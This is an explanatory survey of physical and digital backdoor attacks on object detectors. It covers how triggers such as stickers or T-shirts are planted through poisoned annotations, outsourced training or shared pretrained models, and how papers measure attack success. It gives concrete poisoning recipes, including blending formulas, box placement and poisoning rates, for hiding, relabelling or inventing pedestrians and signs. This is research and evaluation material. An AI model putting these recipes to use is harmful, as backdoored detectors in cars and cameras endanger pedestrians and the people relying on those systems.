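# Physical backdoors in object detectors: hiding, relabelling and inventing objects

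## How object detectors work and how a backdoor gets in

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "stop sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Unlike an image classifier, which gives one label to the whole image, a detector has to locate every object. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots depend on detectors.

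A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. On ordinary images, a backdoored detector performs about as well as a clean one. When the trigger is in view (a sticker, a particular T-shirt, a coffee mug), the detector misses an object, gives it the wrong label, or reports something that is not there. A physical trigger is a real object in front of the camera, while a digital trigger exists only as pixels pasted into the image file. Success with digital triggers may not carry over to physical ones, and *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap among the limitations of earlier attacks.

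### From a street photograph to a list of boxes

A frame from a dashboard camera might show a woman waiting at the kerb, a parked car behind her and a stop sign on a pole. The detector's correct output has three entries, each with a class and the coordinates of a box. People annotate training images in the same form.

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, described about the simplest way to get there. Their detector, YOLO, resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. For every cell the network outputs two candidate boxes, so an image always yields 98 candidates, whether the street is crowded or empty. Each candidate carries a confidence value, defined as

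Pr(object) × IoU

The left-hand factor is the probability that the box contains any object. Many detectors output it as a separate value called objectness. IoU, or intersection over union, measures how well two boxes coincide by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000 in total, which gives an IoU of about 0.67. The IoU in YOLO's confidence value is an estimate of how well the candidate box fits the true one.

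The network also outputs class probabilities for each cell, assuming that the cell holds an object. A box's final score for a class is its confidence multiplied by that class's probability. If the best box around the woman has a confidence of 0.9 and "person" has a probability of 0.95, the box scores about 0.86. The detector then discards boxes that score below a threshold set by the operator. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) shows only boxes that score above 0.5.

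Several of the remaining boxes usually sit on the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) clears them up. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of a recent member of the YOLO family, gives the rule as a formula:

s_i stays as it is if IoU(M, b_i) < N_t, and becomes 0 if IoU(M, b_i) ≥ N_t

Here M is the highest-scoring box, b_i is any other box, s_i is that box's score and N_t is a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.5, the procedure removes a second box on the woman, 20 pixels to the side, because its overlap with M is 0.67. It then repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that is left, and the boxes that remain at the end form the final list of person, car and stop sign.

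This pipeline makes some attacks harder than others. To hide the woman, an attacker has to push every candidate that sits on her below the threshold, because the detector will report her if even one stays above it. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the main reason why hiding an object is harder than relabelling it. Inventing a person takes only one candidate above the threshold. Relabelling can also go wrong, because a detector can return two boxes for one object, one with the false label and one with the true label.

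### Three detector designs

YOLO is a one-stage detector: it produces boxes and class scores together in a single pass over the image. Many detectors start from anchors, which are preset reference boxes that the network shifts and stretches to fit. FCOS, a one-stage design from 2019, does not use them. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that FCOS makes a prediction at each location of the image and adds a "centre-ness" estimate, which favours boxes predicted from near the middle of an object. Each box is described by four distances, from the location to each side of the object. YOLO has changed a good deal since 2015, and some versions no longer need NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a model with two output paths. One is trained with a single prediction assigned to each object and skips NMS. The other keeps many predictions per object and uses NMS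 for the highest accuracy.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits the work into two stages. A region proposal network slides over the features that earlier layers extracted from the image, and at each position it scores nine anchors (three sizes in three shapes) as "object" or "not object". An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. NMS with an overlap limit of 0.7 thins the resulting boxes to about 2,000 proposals, and the best-ranked, often 300, go on to the second stage. That stage gives each proposal a class or rejects it as background, and corrects the box. Two-stage detectors tend to be slower than one-stage detectors, and their designers accepted the lower speed for the sake of accuracy.

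Transformer detectors use neither anchors nor NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the first well-known one. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions, each either a box with a class or a special "no object" label. For COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, it outputs 100, according to *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). During training, an algorithm pairs every annotated object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch in class and box position. A duplicate prediction on the woman is left unpaired, so training pushes it towards "no object" and the network learns not to produce duplicates. *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) improved the training of such models, and its detector has since become a target for backdoor research. In the experiments of Dunnett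 and colleagues, a DINO model without a backdoor scores 50.4 on COCO's standard accuracy measure (mAP), against 39.2 for FCOS and 37.0 for Faster R-CNN.

### Regions without a box become background

Annotators draw boxes around objects, not around asphalt or sky. A detector also needs examples of what to ignore, so all three designs treat any region that no annotation covers as background.

Detectors differ in how they handle predictions that match no object. YOLO trains cells without an object towards zero confidence. Most cells in most images are empty, so Redmon and colleagues halved the weight of their errors to keep them from outweighing the errors from cells with objects. In FCOS, each pixel is either background or inside an object (*NL-FCOS*, 2022). DETR trains every unmatched prediction towards "no object". COCO images contain seven objects on average, so about 93 of DETR's 100 predictions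 are unmatched, and Carion and colleagues cut the weight of this loss term by a factor of ten.

Faster R-CNN applies the principle twice. The proposal stage labels an anchor "object" if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7, or if no other anchor overlaps that box more. It labels an anchor "background" if its IoU is below 0.3 for every annotated box, and it ignores the rest. Training then uses only 256 anchors from each image, at most half of them objects. For the second stage, *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) describes a common recipe in which proposals with an IoU above 0.5 are objects, those between 0.1 and 0.5 are background, and the target for each batch is three background regions to one object.

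Suppose somebody deletes the woman's box from the annotations but leaves her in the picture. Training then treats her pixels as background, just as it does asphalt. One such image does little harm, because thousands of others contain people with boxes. But if every person without a box wears the same blue T-shirt, and everyone else has a box, the shirt is the one feature that separates the two groups. The network can lower its training error by linking the shirt to background, and that link is a backdoor. Ma and colleagues planted a backdoor this way using about 500 video frames, roughly 3% of the training set.

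The sampling rules can keep the detector from learning to treat an erased person as background. After Faster R-CNN discards the anchors that cross the image border, about 6,000 remain, and it samples at most 256 of them on each pass. Ma and colleagues suspect that the erased person therefore turns up too rarely as a background example. The second-stage recipe should make this worse, because it draws background only from regions whose IoU with an annotated object is at least 0.1. An erased person who stands well away from every annotated object has an IoU of zero with all of them, and so is excluded.

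### BadNets and the stop sign

The idea of a backdoored detector goes back to *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who used a Faster R-CNN traffic-sign detector and 8,612 annotated images of American roads, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the images and pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower at the bottom of the sign, about the size of a Post-it note. They scaled this picture to the sign's bounding box and changed the annotation from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the detector on the original and altered images together.

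On test images with digital triggers, the detector labelled 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger picture. Its average accuracy on clean images was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a detector without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph proves that a physical trigger can work but doesn't show how often it does.

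Most later attacks follow the same recipe. Chan and colleagues write the altered image as

x_poisoned = α · x_trigger + (1 − α) · x

for each pixel, where x is the original image and α sets the strength of the trigger. With α = 1 inside a small patch the trigger replaces what was there, like a sticker, and with smaller values it becomes a faint overlay. The share of training images that the attacker alters is the poisoning rate. In the notation of Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, training then minimises the sum of two errors:

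Σ L(f(x), y) over clean images + Σ L(f(T(x)), η(y)) over poisoned images

T inserts the trigger, η rewrites the annotation, f is the detector and L is its ordinary training loss. The left-hand sum keeps the detector accurate on clean images, so testing it on clean images does not expose the backdoor. The right-hand sum trains the detector to behave as the attacker intends.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial patch

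A printed pattern can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, took finished image classifiers and searched for a sticker that would make them answer "toaster". They started from a patch p, placed it in many images at random positions, sizes and angles, and used gradient descent to adjust its pixels. Formally they looked for

p̂ = arg max E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

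where A places the patch in image x at location l with transformation t, ŷ is the class they wanted, and the average runs over images, locations and transformations. The weights of the classifiers never changed. In their physical demonstration a classifier gave "banana" 97% confidence for a table with a banana on it, and "toaster" 99% once the printed sticker lay beside the fruit.

An adversarial patch needs no access to training, but it must be optimised against a model, either the target itself or a set of similar models. Brown and colleagues also built patches on four classifiers and tried them on a fifth. The optimisation determines the pattern, which tends to be garish. Planting a backdoor requires access to the training process, but the attacker can choose almost any trigger. Ma and colleagues used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50.

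Ma and colleagues also compare how often attacks hide people from real cameras. Their backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with 17% to 64% for earlier adversarial patches and printed shirts. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose because each team filmed its own scenes. The lowest and highest of the earlier rates also came from patch methods that attacked an older version of YOLO.

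Gu and colleagues regard adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, which better training might one day remove. A backdoor uses a network's ordinary ability to recognise a feature and respond to it. Gu and colleagues therefore expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone finds a way to prevent adversarial examples.

### Three ways in

An attacker can supply some of the training data. Chan and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a dataset in which a small part of the images and annotations is poisoned, and that the victim downloads it and trains on it. The attacker controls only the content of those images and their boxes and labels. The victim chooses the detector design, the loss, the sampling rules and the length of training, and may filter the data first. Filtering is less likely than it sounds. Drawing boxes is so tedious that companies outsource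 it, and Ma and colleagues point out that checking the boxes is just as tedious and that buyers tolerate some mistakes. A missing box around one pedestrian would therefore look like an ordinary mistake.

The attacker can also train the model for the victim. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who lacks the necessary computers and sends a contractor the training data and a specification of the network. The contractor returns trained weights, which the customer accepts if they reach an agreed accuracy on private validation images. A dishonest contractor can add poisoned images, change the learning rate, rewrite the loss function or set weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture or see the validation images. Dunnett and colleagues rely on this greater control. They add a loss term that penalises the detector for recognising the true class of an object with a trigger on it, and they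 argue that poisoned data alone plants backdoors unreliably. How realistic this level of control is depends on how people obtain their models. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still describe outsourced training and the fine-tuning of downloaded models as common practice.

The remaining route is to publish a backdoored pretrained model. The attacker controls the data, training and weights until the upload, but not the victim's further training, which uses the victim's own data and is often for new classes. Gu and colleagues looked at how people shared pretrained models in 2017 and found little to stop an attacker from replacing one with a backdoored version. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection, was a wiki that linked to 39 models, 22 of which had no checksum for verifying the download. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments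 under it mentioned this.

A backdoor planted this way has to survive the victim's retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American sign network on Swedish signs. Accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with a digital one. In a network that started from clean weights, the same trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. When they multiplied the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% without it. Ma and colleagues filmed a real T-shirt that served as the trigger for a backdoored detector. They added "elephant" and "stop sign" to the detector's classes and retrained all of it. The shirt hid its wearer in 99% of frames before retraining and 79% afterwards. Retraining therefore weakens a backdoor but does not reliably remove it.

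A backdoor can also get in through more unusual routes, such as a tampered software package or a dishonest participant when many parties train one model together. Researchers who study detectors mostly assume one of the three routes above.

### What the attacker can ask for

The stop-sign attack took its goal, changing one label into another, from image classification. The only other early experiment on detectors that Ma and colleagues knew of was also a relabelling attack, which made a detector label a person under an umbrella as a traffic light. Papers on goals specific to detection appeared in 2022. In January, Ma and colleagues made detectors miss people and tested the effect on 19 videos of real scenes. In May, Chan and colleagues described four goals and tested them with digital triggers on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Another kind of attack, which ruins the output for the whole scene,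 dates to 2024, according to Dunnett and colleagues.

The table applies each goal to the earlier street photograph. The trigger is a yellow sticker, and the correct output is person, car and stop sign.

| Goal | Name in papers | Where the sticker is | What the detector returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | OGA | On the empty road | The three correct boxes, plus a "person" on bare asphalt |
| Regional misclassification | RMA | On the stop sign | Person, car, "speed limit" |
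| Global misclassification | GMA | In one corner of the view | Three boxes in the right places, all labelled "person" |
| Disappearance | ODA, cloaking | On the woman's coat | Car, stop sign |
| Detector collapse | Sponge, blinding | Anywhere in view | A flood of false boxes, or none at all |

The goals are related because most detectors either have an explicit background class or treat a box with uniformly low class scores as background. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that disappearance is a special case of regional misclassification in which the false label is "background". One can read generation as the reverse, with a patch of road relabelled as a person. The consequences for a car are quite different, since it brakes unnecessarily for an invented pedestrian but may hit a hidden one.

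## Measuring attack success and clean performance

Researchers measure how well a backdoored detector works on ordinary images with mAP, the standard accuracy score for detectors. They measure how reliably the trigger works with an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered objects, images or video frames on which the attack has its intended effect. Definitions of the intended effect vary between papers, and one attack described below scores 99% under a loose definition and about 24% under a strict one.

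### Precision, recall and mAP

Scoring starts by matching the detector's boxes to the annotated ones. A box is a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and its IoU with an annotated object is above a set limit, often 0.5. Each annotated object can match only one box. All other boxes are false positives (FP), including a second box on an object that already has a match. An annotated object without a match is a false negative (FN). Then

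precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how low a score the operator accepts. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by covering all thresholds at once. Liu and colleagues define it as the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = ∫ P(R) dR, with R running from 0 to 1

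To compute average precision (AP) for one class, we rank all boxes of that class from highest to lowest score. At each true positive, we calculate the precision over the boxes ranked up to that point. AP is the sum of these values divided by the number of real objects. Suppose there are four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, which in order of score are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the missed pedestrian adds nothing, so AP is 2.75 / 4, or about 0.69. The mean of the APs of all classes is mAP. Papers usually print both as percentages.

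The IoU limit greatly affects the result. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a clean DETR model has an mAP of 72.2 with a limit of 0.5, 57.0 with 0.75, and 53.8 averaged over limits from 0.5 to 0.95. Chan and colleagues use 0.5 and Dunnett and colleagues use the average, so their scores are not comparable. It is more useful to compare a backdoored model with a clean one in the same paper.

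That difference is usually small. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) backdoored two versions of YOLO, and mAP on clean COCO images fell by at most 0.9 points. But even a large drop in one class barely changes mAP, because the score is an average over COCO's 80 classes. Chan and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN to miss people who carry a digital trigger. AP for "person" was 56.8 on clean images and 11.2 on triggered ones, while mAP only went from 36.9 to 36.1. They therefore report the AP of the attacked class separately.

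### The measures in BadDet

Chan and colleagues score a backdoored detector in three ways. They run it on clean test images, where its mAP should be close to that of a clean model. They then put triggers into all the test images and score the output twice, once against the annotations the attacker wants and once against the true ones. If the attack works, the first score is high and the second is low.

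In one relabelling test on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 classes, the attacker wanted the detector to label every triggered object "person". The backdoored Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 67.2 on clean images. On triggered images, it scored 80.3 against the attacker's annotations and 29.1 against the true ones. The attacker's annotations don't help measure the success of a disappearance attack that hides people, because they contain no person for the detector to find.

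AP is hard to translate into a number of objects, so Chan and colleagues also define an ASR for each goal. A box counts only if its confidence and IoU are both above 0.5.

| Goal | What counts as a success | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A box of the attacker's class on a trigger | All triggers |
| Regional or global misclassification | A box whose class changes to the attacker's class because of the trigger | All objects of other classes |
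| Disappearance | A box of the attacked class that vanishes, or whose confidence falls from above 0.5 to below 0.5 | All objects of the attacked class |

The right-hand column includes objects that the detector never finds, with or without a trigger. These objects cannot vanish, so even a perfect disappearance attack scores below 100%. Chan and colleagues notice a similar effect in relabelling. Their ASR on Faster R-CNN was 88.2% on VOC but 62.8% on COCO, and they attribute the lower figure to COCO's many small objects.

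Dunnett and colleagues treat these objects the opposite way. They count a disappearance whenever the detector does not report a triggered object's original class, so an object it would have missed anyway raises the ASR. They limit this problem by leaving out small objects. Their trigger measures 10% of the object's shortest side, and they discard triggers under 4 pixels, which excludes objects whose shortest side is under 40 pixels.

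Liu and colleagues count images instead of objects. Under their formula for relabelling to a chosen class, an image is a success if at least one box on a real object has the attacker's label, so a photograph of ten objects with one false label counts as much as one with ten. Their formula for making one class disappear is stricter, since an image is a success only if no object of the attacked class has a box of any class. Under the other two definitions, a pedestrian whom the detector labels as a dog counts as having disappeared, although a car would probably brake for a dog too.

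### Kept labels

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues re-tested several attacks and criticised how earlier studies had measured success. Their first objection is that relabelling can leave two boxes on an object, and ASR counts a success as soon as one has the false label, even if the other still has the true one.

Suppose a detector is shown 100 stop signs, each with a trigger, and puts a "speed limit" box on 95 of them and a "stop" box on 60. ASR is 95%, but 60 signs have kept their true label, so at most 40 can be truly relabelled, with a "speed limit" box and no "stop" box. The exact number depends on the five signs without a "speed limit" box. If none of the five has a "stop" box either, the detector has missed them altogether and has truly relabelled only 35 signs. If all five have a "stop" box, it has truly relabelled 40.

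Dunnett and colleagues therefore report a second number, the true detection rate (TDR). It is the share of triggered objects whose original class the detector still reports, and it is 60% in this example. The two rates together pin down the result fairly well:

ASR − TDR ≤ share truly relabelled ≤ the smaller of ASR and 100% − TDR

If ASR is below TDR, the lower limit is zero. A repeat of the relabelling attack from *BadDet* on an FCOS detector, with digital triggers on COCO, gave an ASR of 99.5% and a TDR of 75.9%, so the detector had truly relabelled only about 24% of the objects.

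The criticism is a little harsh on Chan and colleagues, because their score against the true annotations does rise when signs keep their labels, with each surviving "stop" box counting as a true positive. But you can't work out from an mAP of 29.1 how many signs kept their label.

Disappearance attacks don't need a separate TDR. Dunnett and colleagues define ASR for these attacks as the share of triggered objects no longer detected as their original class, so ASR and TDR always add up to 100%.

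### Why a low mAP does not prove that objects vanished

Some studies judge disappearance attacks by the drop in mAP on triggered images, but mAP also drops when a detector finds every object and adds extra boxes.

Suppose a test set contains ten people and the detector finds them all with no false detections, giving an AP of 1.0. After an attack, it still finds all ten but returns a second box for each person, scored just below the first. Correct and false detections now alternate in the ranked list. Precision at the k-th person is k / (2k − 1), so the values run from 1, 2/3 and 3/5 down to 10/19, with an average of about 0.61. AP has fallen by more than a third even though the detector still finds every person. If all ten duplicates had ranked below the last correct box, AP would have stayed at 1.0.

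This has happened in practice. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, planted a disappearance backdoor by shrinking the annotated boxes of triggered objects to zero width and height. They judged it by AP-based scores alone. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack and often saw duplicate boxes and "phantom" boxes near the objects, which they think the zero-size annotations cause. They then measured both mAP and ASR on triggered COCO images, for this attack and for their own:

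| Detector | Luo and colleagues: mAP | ASR | Dunnett and colleagues: mAP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.9 | 28.7% | 0.3 | 97.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8 | 44.4% | 0.1 | 98.5% |
| DINO | 0.2 | 97.9% | 0.9 | 97.6% |

FCOS still detected more than 70% of the objects under the older attack, and Faster R-CNN detected more than half, although all six attacks look almost completely successful when measured by mAP.

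AP can also understate an attack, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. If a trigger lowers the score of every person from 0.9 to 0.4, and no false box scores higher than that, AP does not change. But an operator who discards boxes below 0.5 would see no people. An ASR with a fixed confidence threshold catches this case.

### Convenient triggers

Testing an attack only with the trigger size and position used in training also makes it look more effective than it is. A sticker on a real object looks smaller from further away, and the attacker may not be able to choose where on the object it goes.

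Dunnett and colleagues show the effect of trigger size with Align, a clean-annotation attack from 2023 originally tested with a digital trigger of one fixed size. With a fixed-size trigger, Align hid 61.8% of objects from Faster R-CNN. When the trigger scaled with the object, the rate fell to 38.2%. The rates for FCOS and DINO fell by similar amounts. Training with triggers of random sizes closed the gap on Faster R-CNN, with rates of 61.6% for the fixed-size trigger and 61.9% for the scaled one.

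The evidence on trigger position is mixed. Chan and colleagues moved the trigger to random places inside the object's box, in both training and testing, and ASR barely changed (from 88.2% to 88.3% for relabelling and from 67.3% to 67.8% for disappearance). Their test is an exception to Dunnett and colleagues' statement that all earlier attacks used a single fixed position. When Dunnett and colleagues tried the same relabelling attack on traffic signs with FCOS, ASR fell from 93% with fixed positions to 85% with random ones, while TDR rose from 34% to 67%. Random placement thus weakened the attack mainly because the detector kept more of the original labels, which Chan and colleagues' 2022 ASR did not count. Liu and colleagues average ASR over trigger positions across the whole image.

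Dunnett and colleagues propose a protocol that scales the trigger to the object, varies its position and puts it on only one object at a time, so a photograph with seven suitable objects becomes seven test images. If every object had a trigger, nobody could tell whether a car vanished because of its own trigger or the one on the pedestrian beside it. On traffic signs they place the trigger high, low, in both places or at random, but on COCO they always place it in the centre because they consider those photographs too crowded for random placement. The choice of IoU limit matters less, since ASR and TDR for their own attack hardly change until the limit passes 0.8.

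### What a clean detector does with the same trigger

To find out how much of an attack's effect comes from the backdoor, researchers have to run a clean detector on the same triggered images. Even without a backdoor, a detector can miss an object because the sticker covers it, the photograph is too dark or the object is too far away.

Chan and colleagues ran this check for disappearance, and fewer than 5% of objects vanished for the clean models. The check is most useful when an attack is weak. Their attempt to hide sheep reached an ASR of only 37.2%, but the clean model's rate was 4.7%, so the backdoor caused most of the disappearances. Luo and colleagues ran the same check with mAP. Their digital trigger, a white patch over 1% of the object's box, lowered the mAP of a clean Faster R-CNN by 2.2 points and that of the backdoored one by 26.3, so the patch's covering part of the object explains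 little of the backdoored model's drop.

Relabelling also needs a baseline, especially when any wrong label counts as a success. For one of their attack goals, Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if at least one box on a real object has the wrong class. Clean detectors also make this mistake. If a clean detector mislabels 5% of objects, independently of each other, an image with seven objects has a 30% chance of at least one wrong label (1 − 0.95⁷). Liu and colleagues report the clean model's mAP but not its ASR, so it is unclear how much of their 83% ASR for this goal is due to the backdoor.

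A baseline matters even more with real cameras, because distance, backlight and odd angles make clean detectors fail. Zhao and colleagues filmed a person holding an umbrella overhead, which was the trigger, at distances of up to 17 metres. In every video, their backdoored detectors missed the person in more than 96% of the triggered frames. They did not run a clean detector on this footage, but they also filmed similar scenes with the umbrella held in positions that should not activate the backdoor. In those scenes, the detectors missed the person in at most 4.5% of frames. This comparison only partly replaces a clean baseline, because they filmed those scenes indoors at 5.5 metres, where detection is easy.

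### Accidental activations

A backdoor that responds to a blue T-shirt may also respond to other T-shirts. This is a risk for the attacker, because an owner who sees the detector fail around ordinary clothing may investigate. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, 2020) describes such false activations as a weakness peculiar to physical backdoors. The study covered face recognition, not object detection, and measured how often each of many accessories activated a backdoor. Headbands of several colours and hats often activated a backdoor trained on a bandana. In one set of models with a sunglasses trigger, all 15 pairs of test sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and 26 other accessories did so more than half the time on average.

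ASR cannot reveal this problem because it is measured only on cases where the real trigger is present. A detector that missed every person would have a perfect ASR for disappearance. Clean mAP would reveal that failure, but not one limited to a kind of shirt that rarely appears in the test images.

Zhao and colleagues measure accidental activations with a false trigger rate, the share of frames without a valid trigger in which the attack takes effect anyway. It averaged between 0.5% and 3.9%, depending on the detector and the attack's goal, and reached 11.0% in the worst video. Most false activations occurred when the umbrella was very close to a position that would have counted as a trigger.

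In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) criticise another T-shirt study, *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023), for not testing shirts with the same pattern in another colour. They include such shirts in their own tests.

### What each kind of study tends to leave out

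| Kind of study | Usual measure | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling with digital triggers | ASR per object or per image | The share of objects that keep their true label, and the ASR of a clean model |
| Disappearance with digital triggers | mAP on triggered images, sometimes ASR | A count of the objects that vanished, and triggers of varied size |
| Tests with a real object and camera | Share of video frames, or example photographs | A clean detector on the same footage, and similar objects that are not the trigger |

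Studies with digital triggers seldom test similar objects either, although a pasted square has fewer natural look-alikes than a shirt or a mug.

Physical tests also differ greatly in size. Luo and colleagues printed their patch, stuck it on objects such as scissors and a phone, and showed example photographs without a success rate. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives rates over 100 consecutive frames for each combination of angle and distance. Zhao and colleagues used nine videos with 17,100 frames in total, which is less than five minutes of film at 60 frames per second. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the number of videos is a better guide to the size of that test than the number of frames.

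## Making the detector report objects that are not there

A generation attack makes a detector report an object where there is none. For example, the attacker puts a trigger on an empty stretch of road, and the detector reports a person there. Chan and colleagues reached success rates above 95% with this attack in 2022, and later studies have tried fainter triggers, newer detectors and looser definitions of success. Nearly all of the evidence comes from triggers added to image files rather than placed in a physical scene.

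### Annotating a person who does not exist

To poison a training image, Chan and colleagues pick a random position and blend in a small chessboard pattern at half strength. They keep every correct annotation and add one more box, centred on the pattern, with the class they want the detector to report. If the trigger's top-left corner is at (a, b), the trigger measures W_t by H_t pixels and the new box measures W_b by H_b, then the box runs

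from (a + W_t/2 − W_b/2, b + H_t/2 − H_b/2) to (a + W_t/2 + W_b/2, b + H_t/2 + H_b/2)

The main experiments use a trigger of 9 by 9 pixels and a "person" box 30 pixels wide and 60 tall, centred on the trigger. If the trigger's top-left corner is 100 pixels from the left edge of the image and 200 from the top, its centre is at (104.5, 204.5) and the box runs from (89.5, 174.5) to (119.5, 234.5).

The trigger fills only 81 of the box's 1,800 pixels, or 4.5%. The rest shows whatever was already in the image, such as asphalt, sky or part of a parked car. This background varies between images, so the detector learns to rely on the chessboard, the only thing all the phantom people share. When the trigger is near the edge of the image, the formula puts part of the box outside the image. A trigger at (0, 0) gives a box that starts at (−10.5, −25.5), so an attacker would have to clip such boxes or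 keep triggers away from the edge.

Chan and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10%, added the altered images to the clean ones and trained the detector as usual. VOC 2007 has about 5,000 training images, so roughly 500 false "person" labels were enough to plant the backdoor on that dataset.

### One more way for a person to look

A detector learns to group very different pictures under "person", such as a cyclist seen from behind, a face close up, or a pair of legs under a car door. The generation attack adds the trigger, a chessboard, to that group. Clean training images rarely contradict this because few of them contain a chessboard, and an empty road without one still counts as background. To hide a person, by contrast, the trigger has to outweigh the head, arms and legs, which the detector has learned to recognise from thousands of clean images.

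The training rules also help the attacker. If a person's box is deleted from the labels, Faster R-CNN may seldom sample that region as background, but it assigns at least one anchor to every added box.

The results of Chan and colleagues fit this explanation. ASR was 98.1% on VOC and 95.4% on COCO for Faster R-CNN, and 98.3% and 95.8% for YOLOv3. The phantoms had an average confidence above 0.95, and more than 95% of them scored above 0.98. They were easier to find than real people. On VOC, the backdoored Faster R-CNN's AP for "person" rose from 76.1 on clean images to 89.1 on triggered images whose annotations included the phantoms.

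Chan and colleagues' attacks with other goals worked less well, even though they altered more images and used a trigger with ten times the area. Relabelling single objects had an ASR between 59% and 88% with 30% of the images altered, and disappearance had an ASR between 55% and 80% with 20% altered. Part of this gap comes from their ASR definitions, because objects that the detector never finds lower the relabelling and disappearance rates but not the rate for invented objects.

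A test with a rarer class avoids some of this doubt. When Chan and colleagues chose "sheep" instead of "person", the generation attack still reached 98.7%, but the disappearance attack reached only 37.2%. An attacker can add as many false sheep as necessary to any training image, but hiding sheep requires training images with real sheep in them, and the poisoning rate for that attack was only 1%.

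The backdoor also survived retraining better than the others. Chan and colleagues trained detectors on poisoned COCO images, then retrained them on clean VOC images. Generation ASR was still 93.8% for Faster R-CNN and 92.1% for YOLOv3, whereas relabelling ASR was about 18% for both. They suggest that a generation backdoor depends only on the trigger, while a relabelling backdoor also depends on what the objects look like, which differs between the two datasets. For instance, "tv" means a television in COCO but also covers computer monitors in VOC.

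### Fainter triggers and looser tests

Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, planted a generation backdoor with correct annotations by pasting the trigger onto real objects of the chosen class. The class was "hair dryer", which is so rare in COCO that they altered only 0.16% of the images. The generation attack succeeded more often than the disappearance attack on all four detectors they tried. Clean detectors run on the same triggered images reported a hair dryer at the trigger at most 0.4% of the time, so the backdoor explains nearly all of the effect.

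Generation may not always be the easiest goal. Cheng and colleagues found that on YOLOv3, the disappearance attack worked well after a single pass through the training data, while generation took slightly longer. They suspect that a detector easily links a trigger to background because both consist of simple textures, while a class such as "hair dryer" depends on more abstract features.

A stronger exception comes from Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, who made the trigger nearly invisible. The altered image is

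T(x) = x + μ · g(x), with no pixel of g(x) larger than ε

Here g is a small network that produces a faint pattern for image x, and μ is a mask that equals 1 inside a chosen rectangle and 0 elsewhere. Shin trained g together with the detector, which requires control of the training process. The limit ε was 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for two versions of YOLO. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, the larger limit is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

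The rectangle has a random position and size, and the added annotation has the same outline. An attacker can therefore choose the phantom's size when applying the trigger, which the fixed 30 by 60 box does not allow. But generation had the lowest success rate of Shin's three goals on every detector. On Faster R-CNN it reached 87.1%, compared with 95.0% for relabelling and 98.3% for disappearance.

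This is probably because the detector has to work out the phantom's outline from a very faint pattern, whereas a disappearance attack only has to lower the score. Shin counts a success only if the new box has an IoU above 0.5. A phantom in the right place that is 30% too narrow and 30% too short has an IoU of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) and counts as a failure, although a car would probably still brake for it.

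More recent studies use much looser tests. In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025) built one backdoor that can hide, relabel or invent objects, depending on which trigger the attacker applies. Each trigger is a faint tile of 30 by 30 pixels, repeated across the entire image. To teach the detector to invent objects, they added a shifted copy of every real box to the training annotations, so the invented objects tend to appear close to real ones of the same class. An image counts as a success if the detector returns more boxes with the trigger than without it, so one extra box on a real pedestrian is enough.

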